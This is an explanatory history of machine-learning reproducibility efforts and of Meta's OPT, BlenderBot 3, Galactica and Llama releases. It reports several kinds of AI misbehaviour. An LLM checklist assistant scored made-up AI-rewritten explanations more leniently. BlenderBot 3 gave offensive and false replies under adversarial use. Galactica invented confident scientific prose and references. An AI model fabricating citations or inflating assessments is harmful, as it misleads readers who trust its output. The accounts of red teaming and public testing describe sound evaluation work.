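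Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, checked more of the questions. They compared 119 "yes" answers from the checklists of 15 NeurIPS papers with the papers themselves. They agreed with 86.6 per cent and found 16 wrong, or about one per paper. Fifteen papers are too few to give a reliable rate for the conference, and some of the questions call for judgement. Still, the result suggests that most authors answer honestly, but that a reviewer should not accept any particular "yes" without checking it.

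In the NLP data, papers with more "yes" answers generally had higher acceptance rates, but those with "yes" to every question fell below the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some of these authors had simply ticked every box because the submission form would not let them leave the checklist blank. The pattern also suggests that reviewers were judging the papers themselves and not the checklists.

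A larger study of box-ticking examined a related checklist. Since 2021, many NLP authors have filled in a checklist largely based on the NeurIPS one, according to ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for the main NLP conferences. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected the checklists of 3,214 papers from a 2025 conference. Authors who answer "no" are supposed to explain why. Of 2,074 such explanations in the main part of the conference, 213 were empty and 721 ran to ten words or fewer, together about 45 per cent.

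Jinnath and Zhao counted all of these as poor or bad-faith answers, which is harsh, because a four-word answer like "The data are confidential" is adequate. They also found that authors said "yes" more often to the questions on data and experiments than to those on ethics and social effects. Over half of the authors did not discuss any risks of their work, and authors who answered "no" to that question were the most likely to leave the explanation blank. The evidence of box-ticking is therefore strongest for questions that came from outside Pineau's checklist. But explanations across the whole form often lacked detail, and the sections that authors cited to support a "yes" sometimes did not address the question.

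Checking every checklist answer by hand would take reviewers a long time, so NeurIPS tried a language model. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they describe in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. For each question, the assistant read the author's answer, the explanation and the whole paper, then gave written comments and a score. Only the authors saw the results. Volunteers used it 234 times on 184 papers, and every time it recommended improvements on between 8 and 13 of the 15 questions, even though the researchers had told it to use its lowest score sparingly.

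Of the 63 authors who answered a survey afterwards, 70 per cent found the assistant useful. The most common complaint was inaccuracy. In one case the assistant treated a thought experiment as a real one and requested details of the set-up. Fourteen authors said they would improve their explanations on the checklist, but only six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. Among 40 papers that authors submitted twice, more than half of the rewritten explanations at least doubled in length.

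Goldberg and colleagues also tried to fool the assistant by having an AI system rewrite the explanations. The assistant's scoring became significantly more lenient, even where the new explanations were made up. An author could therefore get a better score without changing the research.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) extends this criticism, arguing that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution" because an author who has invented results can fill it in as easily as anyone else. The assistant has the same weakness, since it can establish only that a paper claims to report error bars. The paper is right that neither can catch fraud, but Pineau designed the checklist for researchers who leave things out, and the studies of 2017 and 2018 had found many of them.

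### Mistakes that honest answers leave in place

A harder problem is that a researcher can answer every question truthfully and still be wrong. One common cause is data leakage, in which the way researchers collect, select or prepare their data gives a program information it would not have in real use, which inflates its score. Suppose the hospital's archive holds two copies of some X-rays. A random split will put one copy of some films in the training set and the other in the test set, and the classifier can get those right by remembering them. The team would still truthfully answer "yes" to the item on how it split the data.

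In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered earlier reviews from 17 fields, including medicine, genomics and computer security, and counted 329 papers affected by leakage and related errors. They regard this as a lower bound, because most of the reviewers had read the papers without examining the code. They also examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All of these papers suffered from leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which let information about the test cases into training. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, none of which a reader could have found from the papers alone,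 the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that existing checklists do not address leakage, and they class Pineau's among those written for a particular research community. The civil-war results were reproducible in Pineau's narrow sense, since the same code and data would have given the same inflated scores. For Kapoor and Narayanan, reproducibility also requires the analysis to be correct, so part of the dispute is about definitions. They studied scientists who use machine learning as a tool, whereas most NeurIPS authors develop the methods. But the X-ray team could publish at NeurIPS too, and a reader who saw its "yes" answers might easily trust the 90 per cent figure too much.

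Their alternative is a "model info sheet", on which researchers must argue that each kind of leakage is absent. For the X-ray classifier, the team would have to explain how it knows that no film appears in both the training and the test set. This requires more than a tick, and writing the explanation might prompt someone to look for duplicates. But the sheet is still the researchers' own account, and a team that has overlooked a source of leakage may sincerely but wrongly argue that there is none.

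### From class project to conference track

Unlike the checklist, the reproducibility challenge has people rerun experiments. It continued after 2019 as the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, and in 2020 its organisers opened it to papers from seven conferences. The University of Amsterdam built a course around it. But researchers still gained little from repeating other people's work, because reviewers in machine learning reward novelty. From 2023 the organisers published the reports in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which is better known in the field than *ReScience C*, and in 2025 they held their own conference at Princeton University.

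In 2026 the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*. Studies must first pass peer review at TMLR, and the organisers will then select some for presentation in Sydney in December. The organisers want careful failures to reproduce a result as much as confirmations, and they also invite studies in which AI systems try to reproduce results. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment.

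*Position* (2025), a paper calling for a "Refutations and Critiques" track, complained that machine-learning conferences had no official way to correct flawed work they had published. The new track partly addresses this by letting researchers who find such flaws present them at the same conference as everyone else. But the announcement includes no procedure for correcting the original paper. The challenge, which began as a way to check many papers quickly, is now a way to publish a few thorough studies, and the demanding journal review will probably exclude many students, who made up most of the early participants.

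### Models that only their makers can retrain

All three parts of the programme depend on someone other than the authors being able to rerun the experiment, and with the largest models often nobody can. A company might train a language model once, on thousands of processors for several months. Its researchers could fill in the checklist honestly, reporting one run, no error bars because of the cost, and a full description of the hardware. A reader would then know exactly what repeating the training requires but be unable to afford it. Nobody, including the company, would know whether a second run with a different seed would score the same.

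Secrecy, as well as cost, can prevent replication. Other teams could rebuild AlphaGo and BERT because the developers had published how the systems worked. If a company keeps its training data and methods secret, even a rival with just as many processors cannot repeat the experiment. Outsiders also cannot rule out leakage, because they cannot search the training text for the test questions.

Researchers who use such a model through a hosted service also depend on the provider to keep the same version available. In another part of their study, Liu and Shah wrote 13 short papers, each with a deliberate error, and GPT-4 found the error in seven. They used it through ChatGPT and recorded two builds, dated 3 May and 12 May, so the service had changed while they were working. Another team could use the same papers and instructions, but only OpenAI could supply the same builds. Liu and Shah also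 tried eight other models available in 2023, including several whose weights researchers could obtain and keep, but none of the eight found a single error.

The checklist assistant also gave a different verdict 19 per cent of the time when authors resubmitted a paper without changing an answer or its explanation. Some authors may have changed the paper itself, and Goldberg and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a setting that lets its output vary, so they could not separate the possible causes. But three authors complained that the comments had changed when nothing else had.

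Pineau's checklist items are a poor fit for research that tests a hosted model. At the NLP conferences of 2020 and 2021, 22 per cent of authors had already marked every hyperparameter question "not applicable", and some explained that they had not trained a model. An author who tests a hosted model can share the code, the questions and the answers, but has no control over the model, which is the most important part of the experiment.

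Downloadable weights would solve the problem of the changing service, because a later team could run the same model on the same 13 papers, but they would not let anyone repeat the training. In 2022 Meta's laboratory, which Pineau co-led, partly filled that gap by publishing the logbook of a large model's training.

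## Meta's first open language models: OPT-175B, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica, 2022

The logbook was for OPT-175B, a general language model that Meta released to researchers in May 2022. In August Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot fine-tuned from OPT-175B, and in November it released Galactica, a model for scientific writing. Pineau expected outsiders to find faults in such models and help repair them, so the three releases are a test of that expectation.

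Meta gave some outsiders the weights and others only a public demonstration, a website where they could type messages and read the model's replies. Visitors to the website cannot see inside the model, but they far outnumber researchers and try things a researcher may not think of.

| Model | Weights | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May | Smaller versions for anyone; the largest for approved researchers | None |
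| BlenderBot 3, August | Smaller versions for anyone; the largest for approved researchers | Website for adults in the United States |
| Galactica, November | For anyone | Website, which Meta closed within three days |

### A copy of GPT-3

In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. It sold access to GPT-3 as a hosted service but did not release the weights. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to build a model of the same size and roughly the same ability that other researchers could study directly. They trained nine versions, the smallest with 125 million weights, so that people could also see how a model's behaviour changes with its size.

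At first anyone could download the versions with up to 30 billion weights, and The Decoder (2022) reported that Meta added one with 66 billion on 23 May. Access to the largest version required approval. Meta licensed all of them for noncommercial use only, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). Meta also published the training code, the logbook and a description of the training text, which came to 800 gigabytes of books, news, web pages and Reddit discussions. It did not release the assembled text, so anyone repeating the training would have to collect the public parts and clean them again. Even so, an approved researcher got nearly everything that Pineau later said "open source" should include.

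Pineau was not an author of the paper. Zhang and colleagues thanked her for supporting the project inside the company, and Meta listed her among its advisers on responsible conduct. She also argued publicly for the release in an MIT Technology Review article, which Kathleen Martin reposted on a CompTIA forum. Pineau said that letting others scrutinise your work is an important part of research. Many people in her laboratory had worked at universities and knew how hard it was to build such a model there, so she called sharing this one "a no-brainer". She said the team had deliberately matched GPT-3's toxicity as well as its accuracy, to give researchers a similar model to study.

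In remarks reported by Slator, a news site on the language industry, Pineau accepted that the release carried "a non-zero risk" of harm, as well as a risk to Meta's reputation. But she rejected withholding a model just because it might be dangerous, calling that "not a research mindset". She argued that people around the world disagree about what speech is acceptable, so many different people should help decide how a model behaves.

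Pineau did not say how large the risk of harm would have to be before she would withhold a model. Meta treated the risk as more than trivial, requiring people to apply for access to the largest version. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pointed out that OPT could produce harmful text both directly and through what others built on it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who often criticises language models, applauded the transparency. *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that Meta had other reasons to share the model, as the release might attract engineers, embarrass OpenAI and win some goodwill for a company criticised for spreading hatred and misinformation.

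By 26 July Meta had received more than 4,500 requests for the largest version and approved 668 organisations in 49 countries, about 300 of them universities, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). Staff checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed plan. This screening probably kept out some people who would have misused the model, but it also favoured established researchers, which fits poorly with Pineau's call for many voices.

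### What the engineers wrote down

The engineers on duty filled 114 pages of OPT's log while training the model on 992 processors in a rented data centre. Over two months, hardware failures made them restart the training by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times. In his notes on the log, Glenn Lockwood compared the computing the model needed with the length of the run and calculated that the processors did useful work only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

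The training was also unstable. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, should fall during training, but OPT's rose sharply several times. The engineers then went back to a copy of the weights saved before the spike, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and resumed training. They also tried a different algorithm for making the adjustments, but switched back when progress stalled.

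These details matter for the kind of reporting Pineau had campaigned for. Her checklist included final hyperparameters, but OPT had no single final learning rate, because people kept changing it by hand. Somebody who knew only the planned settings could not have repeated the run. The log records the changes they would need, but it doesn't show which ones helped. Finding that out would have meant repeating part of the training with and without each change, at great expense, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that this is why researchers usually leave such details out of their papers.

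Zhang and colleagues wanted the release to save other people from repeating the training. They estimated that training OPT-175B had emitted the equivalent of 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about one-seventh of an outside estimate for GPT-3, and warned that further attempts to replicate a model of this size would add to these emissions. In 2019 Pineau had wanted other teams to rerun experiments, but the OPT weights were partly a substitute for rerunning the training.

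The carbon figure covers only the main run. Zhang and colleagues put the total at roughly twice as much once they included trial runs, smaller models and time lost to failures. *BLOOM* (2022), a paper on a model of similar size built by a large volunteer project called BigScience, lists electricity use of 324 megawatt-hours for OPT and 1,287 for GPT-3. OPT therefore used about a quarter of the energy, and the rest of the difference in emissions came from cleaner electricity. The BLOOM model used more energy than OPT, at 433 megawatt-hours, but emitted only 25 tonnes.

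### Faults that Meta reported itself

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-3 on the MultiRC reading test through OpenAI's hosted service, but could not reproduce the score OpenAI had published. They suspected that the two teams had run the test differently but could not confirm this with access only to the hosted service, a limitation that supports Pineau's case for sharing weights.

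They then tested their model for bias and toxicity and published mostly unflattering results. The CrowS-Pairs test uses pairs of sentences in which one expresses a stereotype and the other does not. OPT-175B rated the stereotype as more likely in 69.5% of pairs, compared with 67.2% for GPT-3, and did worse than GPT-3 in seven of the nine categories, including race and gender. The two models scored almost the same on StereoSet, another test of stereotypes.

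To measure toxicity, Zhang and colleagues had OPT continue the openings of 10,000 texts, 25 times each. Its continuations were more toxic on average than those of GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. They suspected that unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training text were the cause. The same discussions may have helped OPT recognise hate speech, which it did better than GPT-3. The team could not be sure of that comparison, because OpenAI might have added safety controls to its service that outsiders could not see.

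Zhang and colleagues wrote that OPT tended to produce toxic language even after fairly harmless prompts, and that such models were "premature for commercial deployment". They left out known ways to reduce the problem because they wanted to replicate GPT-3. Pineau told reporters at the time that a state-of-the-art model should also be state of the art in responsibility. OPT did not meet that standard by its makers' own measurements, though they were unusually frank about it.

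There is little early evidence on whether outside researchers found faults in OPT that Meta had missed. Meta's July account lists what applicants wanted the model for, such as protein design, translation, data compression and ideas for quantum physics. The only entry on bias concerns survey interviews, and none is about measuring or reducing OPT's own toxicity. The list dates from less than three months after the release and describes plans, not results, so it cannot show that the scrutiny failed. But the faults known in 2022 were mostly ones that Meta had published. The first well-documented attempt to repair them also came from Meta, where another team fine-tuned OPT into a chatbot.

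### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) built BlenderBot 3 by training OPT-175B further on conversations, including some about safety. For each new message, the chatbot first determines whether it needs to search the internet or consult its notes from earlier in the conversation. If it searches, it writes a query, selects a useful passage from the results and bases its reply on it. Filters screen for offensive replies, and the chatbot may change the subject when a topic looks sensitive.

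Until then, most researchers had tested chatbots with paid workers, who follow instructions and may not talk like ordinary users. Shuster and colleagues wanted to collect the public's conversations with the chatbot, use them to improve it and share them with other researchers. They cited the reproducibility report by Pineau and colleagues as a reason for sharing the model, code and conversations.

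The website opened on 5 August 2022. Visitors had to be over 18, accept that the chatbot could make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke offensive ones on purpose. Many visitors seem to have ignored the last condition, which ruled out red teaming, the most direct way to find the faults that Meta wanted to know about.

Within days, people were posting the chatbot's worst replies. Fortune (2022) reported that a screenshot from the journalist Jeff Horwitz showed it saying that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". The chatbot also gave conflicting opinions of Donald Trump and called Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, the world's greatest president. Information Age reported that it claimed Trump was still the US president. Mitchell had warned in May about what people might build on OPT, and Meta's own chatbot was the first prominent example.

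Pineau replied on 8 August in a signed note, which Meta placed at the top of the original announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). She called some of the chatbot's replies painful to see but said that public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. A quarter of the participants had given feedback, and across 260,000 of the chatbot's messages they had flagged 0.11 per cent as inappropriate, 1.36 per cent as nonsensical and 1 per cent as off-topic.

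She was open about the source of her count, but it understated the problem, because a message counted as inappropriate only if someone flagged it. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later examined 2.76 million of the chatbot's messages, from the launch to 17 November. Users had left about 95 per cent of them unrated and flagged 0.1 per cent as inappropriate. The researchers also paid workers to judge a sample, with three people rating each message and the majority deciding. The workers found 1.1 per cent inappropriate, about eleven times the rate from users' flags. At that rate, the chatbot would have sent some 30,000 inappropriate messages in fifteen weeks.

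The users' flags were unreliable in the other direction too. Of 2,272 messages that users had marked as inappropriate, the workers rated 46 per cent as good. Some users may have had stricter standards, and others may have pressed the button as a joke or to mislead the system. Xu and colleagues also used an automatic filter to class about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial, meaning that more than 5 per cent of the messages in them were offensive. In those conversations, 2.4 per cent of the chatbot's replies were inappropriate, compared with 0.6 per cent in the rest.

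This release did lead to an improved version of the chatbot. The team trained a program to predict which replies people would judge good or bad, while trying to screen out misleading feedback. They then retrained the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. In the team's own tests, evaluators rated 94.4 per cent of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the old one. Replies could be rated bad for being dull or nonsensical as well as offensive. Xu and colleagues reported that the new version gave safer replies in difficult conversations but was still far from perfect. They published the work in June 2023, ten months after the launch, and released more than 353,000 conversations for others to use.

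Meta had warned at the launch that the chatbot might be rude or offensive, as Fortune (2022) noted when it reported Pineau's reply, so the public had hardly discovered a new kind of fault. The demonstration gave Meta specific examples, a better estimate of how often such replies occurred, and a large amount of material for retraining. None of this required access to the weights, since journalists and other visitors used the chatbot through a website and Meta's own team fixed it. The episode supports Pineau's claim that public testing is valuable, but a company can also run a public test while keeping its weights secret.

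### Galactica and false science

Galactica came out on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes, as well as scientific websites, encyclopedias and millions of chemical compounds and proteins, according to TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta's Galactica AI* (2022). It was supposed to help scientists cope with the volume of published research by finding citations, summarising papers and solving mathematical problems. Meta released the model for anyone to use. Meta and Papers with Code, a site that links papers to their code, also opened a website where people could try it.

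Users soon found that Galactica wrote confident scientific prose that was often wrong and occasionally offensive. A language model predicts likely text, and a false statement in the right style can be as likely as a true one. If asked to review research on chest X-rays, such a model might cite a nonexistent paper and attribute it to a real radiologist and a real journal.

Scientists worried about this more than they had about a chatbot's opinions. Readers partly judge a scientific text by its references, formulas and technical vocabulary, and Galactica could imitate all of them without anyone having done the research. A visitor to the website at least knew that a machine had written the text, but somebody who came across it later might not. Michael Black, a computer scientist, predicted "a mess", and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, said that such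 systems would vastly increase the problem of misinformation, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Meta Took Down its ‘Hallucinating’ AI Model Galactica?*

Meta closed the website on 17 November. A year later, in an interview with VentureBeat (2023), Pineau said Meta had done so to make sure people "were not misled into using it". She described Galactica as a research project with a low-key release, and said people had suddenly expected a product that would write their papers, which was never the intention. She also said it made things up less often than other models because Meta had trained it on scientific literature. VentureBeat gave no measurements to support this, and a model that makes fewer errors can still do more harm if its errors are harder for readers to spot.

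Her account of the launch does not fit well with what Meta said at the time, which gave people reason to expect that Galactica could write their papers. On the day of the release LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, tweeted that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". A November 2022 MIT Technology Review report, *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online*, quoted him and called the promotion reckless for implying that people could always trust the results.

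Meta could have foreseen the problem, because six months earlier Zhang and colleagues had written that OPT-175B could state falsehoods and that this would be particularly harmful in healthcare and scientific discovery. As with BlenderBot 3, the public demonstrated a weakness that Meta's researchers already knew about in general terms, but this time Meta did not publish a repaired version.

Galactica's code was still available for anyone to use after the website closed, as two academics pointed out in The Conversation later that month. Closing only the website makes sense if the main danger was that honest visitors would believe what they read, since most of them would never install the model. It would have done little to stop someone who wanted to produce fake papers in bulk. Pineau's explanation concerned only the danger of misleading honest visitors.

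OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica. ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI had described this weakness in its announcement and offered the system as a general chatbot. Within two months, it had about 100 million monthly users. The comparison partly supports Pineau's view that Meta had misjudged people's expectations. But the critics' concern remains, because ChatGPT's false statements could mislead readers in the same way.

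### After 2022

By 2026 all three models are obsolete for practical use. Meta itself had a newer and more advanced model, LLaMA, by February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). But the smaller versions of OPT have become convenient for researchers to test methods on. *μ-MoE* (2025), a paper on making language models more efficient, still included them. It lists a public download name for every version up to 66 billion weights but leaves the entry for the largest one blank, so Meta had apparently never lifted the access restrictions it set in 2022.

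The training log is also still public, and the guide to OPT's code, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, links to it. Lockwood describes the log as offering a unique view of large-scale training, so developers do not seem to have made a habit of publishing them. A company that publishes its log gives competitors useful engineering advice and shows everybody its mistakes. Pineau's checklist had a conference behind it, but nobody was in a position to ask companies for their logs.

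Galactica had a lasting effect on how Meta released its next models. Pineau told VentureBeat that Meta had not included a guide to responsible use with Galactica, "which we've learned to do", and that if she released it again she would "manage the release". When Meta announced LLaMA, researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights. Asked why, LeCun said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face".

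## LLaMA and Llama 2: the leak, the licence and the meaning of "open source", 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in late February 2023 and required people to apply for access to its weights. About a week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which nearly any company could use commercially at no charge. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but many people who worked on open-source software disagreed. Pineau replied that the existing licences did not suit AI models.

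### A model small enough for one machine

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) presented four versions of the model, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Even the largest was little more than a third of the size of GPT-3 or OPT-175B, yet the paper reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most tests. The 65-billion version was competitive with the best models of the time, although it trailed two of them by a few points on a broad multiple-choice exam.

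They got these results by training small models for an unusually long time. Earlier researchers had worked out which model size performs best for a fixed training budget, and recommended, for example, training a model with 10 billion weights on 200 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). But a developer trains a model once and then pays to run it for every answer, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Touvron and colleagues found that their smallest model, with 7 billion weights, was still improving after a trillion tokens. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so this model took more than three times as much to train as the recommended 10-billion-weight model, but it needs about a third less computation for each token it writes.

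A smaller model also takes less memory. At the usual two bytes per weight, GPT-3 would fill 350 gigabytes, far more than one processor can hold. LLaMA's 13-billion-weight version takes about 26 gigabytes, and its makers ran it on a single graphics processor. Outside developers then shrank the models further, partly by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the smallest version needs about 3.5 gigabytes. According to Schneier on Security's *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter*, developers using home machines were soon getting results nearly as good as those of the huge models. In a 2023 news feature reposted by AI Scholar, Pineau said some of LLaMA's most interesting innovation was in efficiency.

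That efficiency made the restrictions on access matter more than they had for OPT-175B, the largest OPT model, because someone with only a home computer could use a leaked copy of LLaMA but could have done little with OPT-175B.

### The leak

Meta offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society under a research-only licence. A 4chan post leaked them a week after the company began taking requests, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Someone proposed adding the download link to Meta's own code page, CyberScoop reported. Meta would not confirm that the files were genuine, but a researcher who had both versions told The Verge that they matched.

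In a press statement, Pineau said that the model was "not accessible to all" and that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process"; the leak showed that they had succeeded. A Meta spokesperson still defended the company's approach, telling CyberScoop that it balanced "responsibility and openness".

Pineau discussed the leak more frankly with Will Douglas Heaven for his article in MIT Technology Review (12 May 2023). "I still think it was the right trade-off for this particular model," she said, but she was disappointed because such leaks made further releases harder. A year earlier, she had said that withholding a model merely because it might be dangerous was "not a research mindset". Now she said that "you have to make a trade-off between transparency and safety". She said that if her team trained a model on Facebook users' data, for example, it would stay inside the company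 because private information might leak out.

She also said that if the risks grew, Meta, which was releasing models to thousands of people at the time, could "close down the circle" to known academic partners. These partners would have to sign confidentiality agreements forbidding them to build anything with the model, even for research.

Sharing the weights with fewer people would reduce the risk of a leak. Suppose each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then about 63 per cent with 1,000 recipients and about 5 per cent with 50. But a group of 50 would exclude most of the people whose scrutiny Pineau had wanted in 2022, and she did not say how great a risk would justify excluding them.

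### Would large companies keep releasing models?

Heaven was mainly concerned that many smaller projects depended on the generosity of a few large companies. Researchers at Stanford University had fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca, and volunteers had used LLaMA to build another, Open Assistant. Few of these groups could have trained a comparable model from scratch. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told him that most groups could afford to train models of at most 6 to 10 billion parameters. She expected only a handful of organisations to train larger ones.

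EleutherAI began by working out how to copy GPT-3 from what OpenAI had published about it. Nobody could do the same with GPT-4, announced in March 2023, because OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition as well as safety.

Pineau did not promise that Meta would keep releasing its models. She called doing so "the right thing to do right now", but asked herself whether Meta would do the same for the next five years and answered, "I don't know, because AI is moving so quickly." She said that the company's leaders had always supported the approach, though it "doesn't come easily", and that a large company risks more liability than a start-up if it does "something crazy". Meta did later keep some of its models closed.

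She was more definite about the benefits inside the laboratory. She urged her researchers to begin each project intending to release it, because this "sets a much higher bar" for the data they use and the way they build the model. That is plausible, since people who expect strangers to inspect their work have a reason to tidy it up, and it resembles her earlier argument for sharing the code behind experiments.

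### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little it had done to protect the model, and said it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed that risk beforehand.

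They granted that outsiders can find and fix faults in open models, and that open models can stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they thought a company could respond to abuse better if it kept control of its model. As evidence of danger, they said that when asked to write a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, whereas LLaMA was a raw model for researchers that continued whatever text it received. But the difference would not have mattered to a fraudster who had downloaded the files. The senators' complaint about foresight is harder to answer, because Meta had distributed complete copies widely and had no way to recall them.

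They asked nine questions and requested answers by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers, which would have let it keep the weights. Another question was whether Meta had guidelines for deciding when a model was too capable to release. Pineau had given no threshold for this.

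Meta does not appear to have published its answers. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed the company's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research". Pineau's comments to Heaven predate the letter.

Others did reply. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but that it was less capable than the largest closed models and not an unacceptable risk. He added that withholding it would have made little difference, since a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon, a better model. But Falcon came out after LLaMA, so it could not have justified Meta's decision in February. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, worried that politicians could use letters like this one to discourage open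 releases without passing a law.

### Llama 2 and the people who built it

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for "research and commercial use". Meta allowed far more people to use the weights than it had with the first LLaMA, but disclosed less about the training text.

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Group named on the paper | Meta AI | GenAI, Meta |
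| Versions released (billions of weights) | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 7, 13, 70 |
| Training text | 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |
| Permitted users | Approved applicants, for research | Almost anyone who accepts the licence, including businesses |
| Account of the training text | Seven named sources, with the share and size of each | "A new mix of publicly available online data" |

Llama 2 came from Meta's GenAI group, although people often credit Pineau's laboratory, FAIR, with both models. The Verge at first attributed the release of Llama 2 to FAIR and then published a correction. In October 2025 Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, introduced Pineau as having led FAIR and the release of Llama. That fits the first model reasonably well, since its paper gives "Meta AI" as the authors' affiliation and Heaven called Pineau the managing director of Meta AI. Six of the first paper's 14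 authors also worked on the second, so FAIR contributed people and methods to Llama 2. Pineau is not an author of either paper.

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) also reported much more safety work than the first team had. They released both the raw model and a conversational version, Llama 2-Chat, fine-tuned on sample answers written by people and on human judgements of the model's own answers. In one published training sample, an annotator wrote both a request for a brutal, foul-mouthed insult and a polite refusal. The team also had people judge Llama 2-Chat's answers to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They held back a version with 34 billion weights because they lacked time for enough red teaming.

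On these tests, Llama 2-Chat generally looked safer than other open models. Touvron and colleagues warned that the set of prompts was limited, that the judgements were subjective, and that their standards probably favoured their own model. They had tested it only in English, and they told developers to run their own safety tests before using it in a product. This shifted part of the safety testing to people with fewer resources. Anyone could also download the base version, which had no safety training.

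### What the licence forbade

The licence let people run Llama 2, change it and sell products based on it, but with conditions. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. Nobody could use the model to train a competing language model. An acceptable-use policy banned uses such as crime.

Only a few companies were large enough to reach the limit of 700 million users, and they included some of Meta's main rivals. Forrester analyst Andrew Cornwall told Fortune (2023) that Meta wanted to become the default provider and that a free, capable model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. The limit fits that explanation better than a concern about safety, since a company that large is no more likely than a small one to misuse a model.

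Even so, Confino (2023) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* that Zuckerberg said Meta was open-sourcing Llama 2. In its announcement, Meta compared the release to PyTorch, its widely used software for building neural networks. But PyTorch has an ordinary open-source licence, without a user limit or a ban on competing products.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. It requires that users can see the source code, change it and pass it on, and that the licence does not discriminate between people or purposes. Meta's terms conflict with the rule against discrimination, because the user limit singles out certain companies and the acceptable-use policy rules out certain purposes. Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, also concluded that the terms did not fit the usual meaning of "open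 source".

Other critics objected less to the licence than to what Meta had left out. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands called Meta's use of the term "open source" "misleading". *Opening up ChatGPT*, by Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) of the same university, had surveyed the first open projects that resembled ChatGPT. *Open for Business* (2023), a paper on the economics of open AI, describes a long gradient, from systems with one component open for inspection to systems that anyone can examine, reuse and extend. On that view, "open" and "closed" are too crude, and a company can gain open-source software's good reputation while sharing only a small part of its work. Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the paper and runs the AI Now Institute, said in an interview on the institute's site that open-source software had originally also meant transparency and documentation.

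### Pineau's case for new licences

In October 2023 Pineau answered the critics in an interview for the Verge article *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change*. She described Meta's limited openness as a balance between the benefits of sharing information and the possible costs to its business, and she did not claim that Llama 2 met the OSI's definition.

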